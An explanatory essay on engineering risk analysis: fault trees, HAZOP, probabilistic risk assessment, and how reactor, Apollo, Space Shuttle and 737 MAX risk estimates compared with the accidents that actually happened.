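H. A. Watson and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories devised the *fault tree* in the early 1960s to study how the Minuteman missile's launch control system could fail, including by launching a missile accidentally. Analysts start with the event they want to prevent and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They join causes with AND where all must happen, and with OR where any one is enough.

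For the chemical vessel, suppose that designers have added two backup pumps:

- The vessel loses its cooling if both of these happen (AND):
  - the main pump stops
  - neither backup pump starts, through one of these (OR):
    - backup A and backup B have separate faults (AND)
    - one cause, such as a power cut, disables both

To calculate probabilities in the tree, analysts multiply the probabilities of independent events joined by AND. For two independent events joined by OR, with probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is very close to *a* + *b* when both are small.

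Say that each backup pump fails to start one time in 100. If the two pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures are common-cause failures, such as a power cut or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on each pump. The shared cause occurs with probability

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

The other 95 per cent of failures still occur separately, so the chance that both pumps have separate faults is

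(0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009

The total is about 0.00059, or roughly 6 in 10,000. If the main pump stops once a year, the vessel will lose its cooling about once in 1,700 years. An analyst who assumed independence would have predicted once in 10,000 years.

A third backup pump of the same kind hardly helps. If the pumps failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But if the same 5 per cent of failures disable all three, the chance is still about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times as high. Designers would do better to give one backup a diesel engine, so that it could run during a power cut.

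The answer depends heavily on the 5 per cent, and analysts often have little evidence for that figure because machines seldom fail together. Analysts can also leave a shared cause off the tree. In the 1970s, analysts nevertheless combined many such trees to estimate how often a reactor would have a serious accident.

### HAZOP and MIL-STD-882

An FMEA starts from a broken part, but a plant can become dangerous while every part works. In the 1960s engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, to find such cases. Designers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant drawings one section at a time. They state what each section should do, then use a fixed list of guide words to imagine how it might do something else. For each departure they look for possible causes, consequences and existing protection, and name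 someone to deal with any gap in that protection.

Applied to the cooling water, the guide words could produce these results:

| Guide word | Departure | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | A mechanic leaves a valve shut |
| More | Too much water flows | A control valve sticks open, and unreacted chemicals build up in the cold vessel |
| Less | Too little water flows | Dirt clogs the strainer |
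| Reverse | Water flows backwards | A backup pump pushes water back through the idle main pump |
| As well as | Something else enters the water | Chemicals leak in through a corroded pipe |
| Part of | The coolant lacks an ingredient | Someone refills the system without antifreeze |
| Other than | Something different flows | Someone connects a steam hose |

Reverse flow shows why the list is useful. The backup pump starts as designed, but the water flows back through the idle pump, where there is less resistance, and bypasses the vessel. A one-way valve prevents this.

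HAZOP depends on the team's knowledge, because the guide words help only if someone knows enough to see what a deviation would do. It also takes a great deal of time.

In 1969 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, a standard for managing safety across a whole military project. It required contractors to identify hazards during design, and it gave them common ways to rank hazards and remedies. The 2012 edition ranks each hazard by combining the severity of the harm with its probability:

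| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard also ranks remedies by preference. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, for example by choosing a reaction that gives off too little heat to burst the vessel. If they cannot, they should add a device that acts automatically, such as a relief valve. Warnings, such as a temperature alarm, come next, and written procedures and training come last. An alarm or a rule protects people only if somebody notices it and does the right thing in time.

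### Reactors and the accident they had to survive

American regulators at first relied on distance to protect people from reactor accidents. In 1950 a committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission suggested keeping the public outside a radius that grew with the reactor's power:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

Here *R* is in miles and *P* is the heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need an empty zone about 17 miles in radius. Power companies wanted to build closer to their customers, so designers offered strong containment buildings in place of some of the distance.

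This led to defence in depth. The ceramic fuel holds most of the radioactive material, and metal tubes enclose the fuel. A thick steel vessel and its pipes contain the tubes and the cooling water, and the containment building surrounds the vessel. Other systems protect these barriers by shutting the reactor down and cooling it.

Regulators decided how strong the protection should be by using *design-basis accidents*, which designers must assume will happen and must show the plant can withstand. In the best known, the largest cooling pipe snaps and water pours from both ends. Designers must also assume that the plant loses outside power and that one piece of emergency equipment fails.

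The chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive material already in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In the large reactor described above, this is about 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. Emergency pumps must flood the core while the containment building holds in the steam. The design passes if calculations show that the fuel stays below a set temperature and that little radioactivity escapes.

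Engineers could carry out this analysis before any such pipe had broken. Its weakness was that it depended on which accidents they chose to analyse. By the mid-1960s reactors had become so large that the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers feared a melted core could break through the containment building. The containment might then fail because the earlier barriers had failed, which undermined the idea that the layers were independent. Regulators responded by requiring better emergency cooling, so they relied more on preventing a meltdown and less on containing one.

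### Apollo's rule against single failures

Apollo's engineers used many of these methods. *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity*, an article by the NASA manager Kenneth Kleinknecht, gives the main rule, which was that wherever possible, no single failure should kill a crew member or stop the mission, and a second failure in the same area should still leave the crew a way to return. Engineers looked for weak points using failure mode and effects analysis and a separate search for single points of failure, then removed or reduced each one over repeated design reviews.

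Apollo's engineers preferred simple equipment and added backups. The spacecraft's engines burned propellants that ignite on contact with each other, so they needed no ignition system. The explosive devices that separated parts of the spacecraft each had two sets of wires. The lunar module, which landed on the Moon, had a backup guidance system with different hardware and software from the main one. Kleinknecht writes that NASA made the two systems different for other reasons, but that the difference kept one programming error from disabling both. *Trends in Human Spaceflight*, a NASA review, found that early American spacecraft relied heavily on backups that differed in design from the main systems.

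Levine, who headed NASA's reliability branch in Houston, wrote in *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control* that about 500 people at NASA and its main contractors worked on reliability. Every potential failure mode needed a response, according to Levine, such as a design change, a test or tighter quality control. The spacecraft was not supposed to fly with any known failure unresolved.

NASA had less faith in calculations of the overall risk. Jones reports that Lusser used his law to predict that Apollo would fail, and then returned to Germany. NASA hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a person on the Moon and bringing him home. Haggai Cohen, a former NASA deputy chief engineer, told IEEE Spectrum that the estimate was below 5 per cent (*The Challenger Disaster*, 1989). He said that NASA's Administrator feared the number would do irreparable harm if it became public,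 and ended the work.

NASA gave up combining reliability figures into an estimate for the whole mission, but it kept some of the figures themselves. NASA (2018) gives the reliability target for one function of the service module, which carried the spacecraft's main engine and supplies, as 0.999985, or 15 failures in a million missions. Levine's list of tasks also included numerical predictions.

The General Electric figure turned out to be far too low, at least if it applied to each attempt. NASA succeeded in six of its seven attempts to land on the Moon. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would be about one in ten million. Jones attributes the error to pessimistic assumptions about how often parts would fail. But a bad estimate was a weak reason to abandon the method, because engineers could have used the same calculation to compare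 risks and find the largest.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the cabin of an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad killed astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. They were taking part in a "plugs out" test, which *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979) describes as a launch rehearsal on the spacecraft's own power.

In space the cabin would hold pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, in which materials burn much as they do in ordinary air, but on the pad it held pure oxygen at 16 pounds per square inch, and most non-metallic materials burn explosively at that pressure. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, George Low, who took charge of the spacecraft programme after the fire, recalls that NASA's people had overlooked the hazard on the pad despite all the checks and "what happens if's".

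The hazard was already known. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* cites a published warning that pure oxygen was an especially great fire hazard on the launch pad, and lists oxygen fires at three American sites between 1964 and 1966. In a report published by NASA, a Senate committee found no adequate explanation for the failure to treat the test as hazardous. Officials had believed they had removed every source of ignition.

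A long run without a fire had also reassured them. The astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the board that investigated the accident, told senators that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of testing experience in pure oxygen. According to NASA's transcript of the hearing, he admitted that "we overlooked the potential hazard" of combining oxygen, combustible materials and a source of ignition. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a fire show only that, under the same conditions, fires start less than about once in 1,000 hours.

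NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the crew could not open the inner hatch as the cabin pressure rose, and rescuers needed about five minutes to open all the hatches.

An FMEA might have included the electrical fault that probably started the fire, but anyone who did not consider how the oxygen would affect nearby materials would have expected the fault to have little effect. Later methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers unsafe decisions as well as broken parts, addressed this kind of gap.

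NASA removed much of the flammable material and designed a new hatch. Kleinknecht writes that the hatch had about 400 parts, but an astronaut could open it with one movement in under ten seconds. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* warned that quick escape would help only on the ground, so the spacecraft had to resist fire. NASA switched to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for launch but kept pure oxygen for flight, partly because its engineers feared that a mixture could give astronauts the bends if the pressure fell suddenly. Apollo first flew with a crew in October 1968, about 21 months after the fire.

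### Testing and flying in steps

In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, George Low called the breadth of testing the most important reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Engineers dropped the parachutes 40 times and the crew capsule 100 times, including 52 capsule drops into water. They also shook and heated components that were otherwise ready for installation. Five per cent failed the vibration tests, and 10.3 per cent failed the temperature tests. Low wrote that if those failures had happened in flight, NASA would probably not yet have landed on the Moon.

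Low also wanted strict control of changes, because any change invalidated the evidence from earlier tests. From June 1967 to July 1969 a board met 90 times and considered 1,697 proposed changes, including a small piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen. It rejected 356 of them.

NASA then planned flights so that each one added as much experience as its people and equipment could absorb. Low's figures for the crewed flights include every anomaly, however minor:

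| Flight | Date | New step | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | First Saturn V rocket, without a crew | |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | First lunar module, without a crew | |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Second Saturn V, without a crew | |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | First crew, in Earth orbit | 22 |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew orbits the Moon without a lunar module | 8 |
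| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew flies the lunar module in Earth orbit | 26 |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Crew flies the lunar module near the Moon | 38 |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Crew lands on the Moon | 22 |

The first Saturn V flight went almost perfectly. On the second, serious defects in the rocket's propulsion and in the section that joined it to the spacecraft caused major failures. NASA ran further ground tests and changed the hardware, and on its third flight the rocket carried the Apollo 8 crew towards the Moon. Two flights were too few to establish the rocket's reliability statistically, so NASA relied on having understood and corrected the causes of the failures.

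NASA gave the anomalies from each crewed flight the same treatment. On Apollo 10, the temperature of a fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, began to swing. The swings did no harm, but engineers could not be sure they would stay small. Within weeks they reproduced the problem on the ground, showed that the swings would remain limited, and wrote procedures to stop them. Low reports that NASA resolved all the anomalies from each flight before the next one.

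Controllers and astronauts also practised emergencies in simulators. In a rehearsal shortly before Apollo 11, the controllers called off a landing because of a computer alarm, although they could have continued. They then worked out the right response to each alarm. When Apollo 11's computer produced similar alarms during the real descent, they told the crew within seconds to carry on.

### Apollo 13 and the limits of foresight

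In April 1970 an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 when the spacecraft was most of the way to the Moon. Jones traces the accident to the safety switches on the tank's heater, which were designed for 28 volts but received 65 when ground crews prepared the tank for flight. The switches welded shut, the heater kept running, and the heat damaged the insulation on wires inside the tank. When the astronauts later turned on the tank's fans, the wires short-circuited and started a fire.

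The burst tank also damaged the other oxygen tank, which began to leak. Low had given the spacecraft's three fuel cells as an example of good backup, since one alone could bring the crew home. But all three drew oxygen from the same two tanks, so a single event disabled them together, much as a power cut would disable both backup pumps at the chemical plant.

The crew survived by moving into the lunar module, which had its own oxygen, batteries and engine. Kleinknecht credits emergency procedures that NASA had prepared in advance, along with the ingenuity of the astronauts and ground team. When carbon dioxide built up in the lunar module, engineers on the ground worked out how to fit the command module's square air filters to the lunar module's round connections, using plastic bags, cardboard and tape. The timing was also fortunate, because Apollo 8's crew had travelled to the Moon 16 months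 earlier with no lunar module to shelter in. NASA later added a third oxygen tank, away from the other two, and a reserve battery.

Tegmark credits Apollo's success to thinking systematically through everything that could go wrong, and its engineers did anticipate a great deal. They used failure analysis to choose the spacecraft's backups, and controllers rehearsed emergencies to work out their responses in advance. But NASA overlooked a fire hazard that others had already described in print, and redesigned the spacecraft in response to a fire that killed three astronauts. It also found serious rocket defects only by flying. Kleinknecht lists experience from the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft among the foundations of Apollo's design.

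Apollo therefore supports a more limited claim than Tegmark's. Planning and testing exposed many faults on the ground, and backups kept others from killing anyone in flight, so engineers had time to correct them. The programme's safety record is also too short to show that the danger was small. NASA launched 11 crewed Apollo missions from 1968 to 1972 and brought every crew home. Even if every flight carried the same risk, that record is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of losing the crew as high as about 24 per cent per flight.

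## How risk predictions held up, 1975 to 2019

In the early 1970s, American analysts used fault trees to estimate how often a reactor's core would melt and how many people a meltdown would kill. Engineers call this method *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA). Reactors and the Space Shuttle have since run long enough that engineers can compare some of the early estimates with what happened.

Officials had once thought such a calculation impossible. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per *reactor-year*, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

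The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. In 1972 it began a study to calculate the risk. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor (not Jens Rasmussen, the Danish accident researcher), led about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the work in 1975 and published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often known by its report number, WASH-1400.

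### From a broken pipe to a melted core

The analysts started from *initiating events*, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. For each complex event, they drew an *event tree*. Starting from the event, the tree splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. Analysts calculate how often it occurs by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each success or failure along the path.

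Suppose that a large cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years. Electric power then fails 2 times in 1,000, and emergency cooling fails once in 100 even when it has power. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give this tree:

| Electric power | Emergency cooling | Core | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Survives | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Works | Fails | Melts | 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 |
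| Fails | Cannot run | Melts | 1/10,000 × 2/1,000 = 1 in 5,000,000 |

Adding the last two rows gives a frequency of 1.2 in a million per reactor-year for core melts caused by broken pipes. The cooling pumps need electricity, so the last row doesn't include a separate probability that they fail. An analyst who overlooked this would multiply by another 1/100 and underestimate that accident's frequency by a factor of 100.

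Rasmussen's team calculated most of the system failure probabilities with fault trees. Reactors had not run long enough to show how often their pumps and valves failed, so the analysts borrowed failure rates from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. They raised some of the rates to allow for the heat and radiation of an accident. For most parts, the highest plausible rate was still 10 or 100 times the lowest. To see how much the result could vary, they had a computer recalculate it many times, drawing a different value for each rate from its plausible range. This accounted for uncertainty about the failures on the trees, but not for failures the analysts had left out.

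The team added up all the accident paths and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors they expected in the United States by about 1980, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 each year. They thought the most likely melt would kill nobody. They combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways, and estimated that the 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many. They thought their accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about 5 in either direction.

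Commercial reactors of this kind had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record showed only that melts were rarer than about 1 in 67 reactor-years. The claim that they were 300 times rarer than that rested entirely on the analysis.

### The 1978 review

Critics attacked the study at once, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate of the likelihood of core melts was too high or too low, but they were certain that the analysts had understated its uncertainty.

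The reviewers found some errors that understated the risk and others that overstated it. The analysts had probably underestimated common-cause failures, and some of their statistical methods were wrong. But they had often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer, and they did not account for operators' ability to improvise. When a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment in 1975, operators used other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

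The group wrote that no event tree can be complete, so any calculation based on one remains open to doubt. It still considered the basic method sound, because the method only applies logic to the failures that analysts put into it. One member, Frank von Hippel, added a footnote doubting that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

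The nuclear industry disputed part of this verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4. It still found that the stated error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary, which the reviewers had called a poor description of the contents. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the commission as saying it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. In March 1979 a reactor core partially melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

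### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other readings led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

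The sociologist Charles Perrow later used the accident to argue that such failures are inevitable in some systems. The Reactor Safety Study had recognised small leaks and human errors as important causes of core melts, but it had not allowed for misleading instrument readings that would lead operators to turn the cooling down.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They had disabled safety systems and let the reactor drift into an unstable state at low power. In this design, the reaction sped up as water turned to steam, and the control rods could speed it up further for a moment as they entered the core. Power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building to hold in the radioactivity.

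The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan withstood the shaking of a magnitude 9 earthquake on 11 March 2011 well enough to shut down. The earthquake cut off outside power, and the backup diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the generators and electrical equipment. It was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. Each reactor had more than one generator, but the same wave disabled nearly all of them. The cores of three reactors melted over the following days.

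### How many melts to count

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared these accidents with the 1975 estimate. They counted three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for every reactor, the probability of three or more accidents in that time would have been only about 4 per cent.

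The comparison depends a good deal on which accidents and reactors it includes. Three cores melted in the Fukushima accident, so it can count as one event or three. A small part of the fuel also melted in some older reactors, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two French reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980.

| What analysts count | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
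|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that came from known risks | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |
| All three major accidents | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Every reactor that melted in them | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times |
| Those reactors, Fermi 1 and the two at Saint-Laurent | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 11 times |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |

The first row is the most favourable to the study. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, and conclude that the study estimated known risks about right but missed several times that much risk. They acknowledge that some people would put Fukushima among the underappreciated risks, which would leave the first row empty.

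It is fair to object to including Chernobyl. The analysts examined two American reactors cooled by ordinary water and treated them as typical of their kind, so their estimate didn't cover a Soviet reactor with a different design and no comparable containment. The last row is also exaggerated, because its count ends soon after the second accident. Counting the three Fukushima reactors as independent failures would be wrong too, because one tsunami caused all three.

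The most natural count gives an accident rate of 1 in 5,000, just inside the study's error range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Three accidents are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they make the industry's view that the study's estimate was 12 times too high hard to defend as a prediction for the world's reactors.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA had stopped making combined risk estimates after General Electric's pessimistic forecast for Apollo, and largely kept to that policy with the Shuttle. Will Willoughby, who had headed reliability and safety for Apollo, told IEEE Spectrum that statistics "have no place in engineering anywhere". NASA's managers nevertheless gave figures for the Shuttle's safety.

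The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a loss was. Managers estimated about 1 in 100,000 and working engineers roughly 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

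The managers had little evidence for such a number. About 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had produced 121 failures, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection of parts might reduce the failure rate of each rocket to below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000, and each Shuttle used two. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be close to 1.

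He made his own rough estimate for the main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of the failures came in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on each mission, so one surprise would mean a rate of

500 / 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

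NASA managers had claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines as well.

Before the *Challenger* accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, that record was consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent, so it did not support the managers' estimate over the engineers'. The whole programme gives a better test. In 135 flights from 1981 to 2011, NASA lost *Challenger* and then *Columbia*, which broke up on its return in 2003. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39 per cent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

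| Source of the figure | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman found | About 1 in 100 |
| Losses on all 135 flights | 1 in 68 |
| NASA's later reconstruction of the first flight | 1 in 12 |

People at NASA recalled different official estimates of the Shuttle's risk. Bryan O'Connor, its director of Shuttle operations, told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that the agency had estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000 before the *Challenger* accident. A study done for NASA immediately afterward estimated it at 1 in 78.

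The reconstruction in the last row comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). Teri Hamlin, a NASA analyst, adjusted the Shuttle's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of flying, to match the spacecraft at earlier dates. She found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. It fell in steps after each of the two accidents, and by nearly a factor of ten over the whole programme.

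The estimated risk sometimes rose as well. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank in order to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More foam then broke off and struck the spacecraft, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 per cent. Foam from the tank later made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, which led to the loss of the spacecraft.

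Press accounts of the reconstruction gave a slightly higher risk than 1 in 12. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper report of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. At those rates, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the reconstruction overstates the risk. Hindsight could well have inflated the estimate, because analysts who know how two Shuttles were lost will give those causes more weight.

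A full PRA would have helped NASA, but it would still have understated the risk. Benjamin and colleagues removed what NASA learned from the two accidents from the model and estimated that the actual risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time.

### What share of hazards do reviews find?

A PRA can include only the failures that someone has thought of, so its accuracy depends on methods for identifying them, such as FMEA and HAZOP. These methods are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check their results against. Researchers can instead apply two methods to the same system and compare the results.

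Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two methods of predicting risks at a British clinic for patients taking blood-thinning drugs, in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014). On the same day, experienced leaders ran two workshops with pharmacists, administrators and software developers. One used a form of FMEA adapted for health care and found 72 risks. The other used the structured what-if technique, which relies on prompts like HAZOP but is quicker, and found 61. Each workshop missed more than half of the risks the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the problems the clinic already knew about from investigations and staff interviews.

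Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* hazards, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m*

The two workshops had at most 30 risks in common, which gives an estimated total of at least (72 × 61) / 30 ≈ 146. Each workshop would therefore have found less than half. The true share may be lower, since two groups tend to notice the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. It may also be higher, if the groups described the same risk in different words. The study covered a single clinic, so it does not show how well a HAZOP team with months to spend would do on a chemical plant.

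Failure records also give a rough measure of how much risk engineers missed at first. New rockets fail often, and the failure rate falls as engineers fix each cause, so a larger fall means they had missed more. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that total risk at the start was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and about 3 times for the American Atlas. The Soviet and Atlas programmes were both under pressure to finish quickly. For the American Delta, total and known risk were about the same, because its designers started from an existing rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

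Across the Shuttle and these rockets, the chance of losing the vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. Some of the improvement probably came from better manufacturing rather than from discovering hazards, although the analysis includes an attempt to allow for this. Benjamin and colleagues propose that engineers keep a margin for risks they have not found, instead of comparing the calculated total risk directly with a safety target.

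### The Boeing 737 MAX

Analysts can also identify the right hazard but misjudge how people will respond to it. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail surface to push the nose down. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Its analysts assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement, counter it with switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut off power to the motor that moved the tail. They therefore rated the failure as "major", a category for failures that make flying harder but do not usually cause a crash. American regulators accept such failures up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. They expect a failure that would destroy the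 aircraft to be rarer than once in a billion hours, and do not allow a single fault to cause it.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the assessment and found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the other effects of a false reading, which include the control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts reporting conflicting speeds and altitudes.

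On 29 October 2018 a false reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots repeatedly pulled the nose up, but MCAS kept pushing it down, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. A Federal Aviation Administration analysis then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. Its pilots had cut off power to the motor but could not move the tail by hand at that speed, and later restored the power.

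The risk of a crash depended heavily on whether pilots could recover when MCAS activated falsely. For example, if the sensor triggered MCAS falsely once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 failed to recover, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours. If half of crews failed, it would crash once in 200,000 hours. Regulators allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each high reading.

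### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for such mistakes. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion gives that probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

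The vertical bar means "given that". Take the report's 1 in a billion, and suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose too that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

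A 1 in 1,000 chance that a paper is flawed is an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that if all journals checked biomedical papers as closely as the leading ones do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors of theory, model and calculation. The prediction for the Castle Bravo bomb test probably rested on a poor model. A calculation error led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

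Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any correction to a risk estimate of 1 in a billion must raise it. The true risk could also be lower, but there is almost no room below that figure. For the same reason, the formula matters much less when the stated risk is already high. If a surveyor gives a house a 10 per cent chance of flooding, the possibility that the surveyor made a mistake does not raise the risk much.

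The formula's weak point is that nobody can calculate the third number, the risk if the argument is flawed, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If that risk were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be only 2 in a billion. The formula therefore gives a reason to distrust very small risk estimates but doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

A second argument can reduce the danger. If it is independent of the first and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But even arguments made by different teams may rely on the same mistaken theory or data.

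### Using PRA to rank weaknesses

Many engineers defend PRA without trusting its totals. If all the failure rates in a calculation are three times too low, the most dangerous fault usually remains at the top of the list, so managers can still see what to fix first. Lewis and colleagues considered the method the best available guide to what matters for reactor safety, and advised using totals only where enough data supported them.

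The Reactor Safety Study had already proved useful in this way. It found that the largest contributor to core melts in one kind of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. The reviewers reported in 1978 that the problem had already been dealt with at those reactors. They also complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors, all of which the study had identified as important. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, a shutdown led to a small leak and operators made it worse. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the earlier study would have become irrelevant if not for a major reactor accident.

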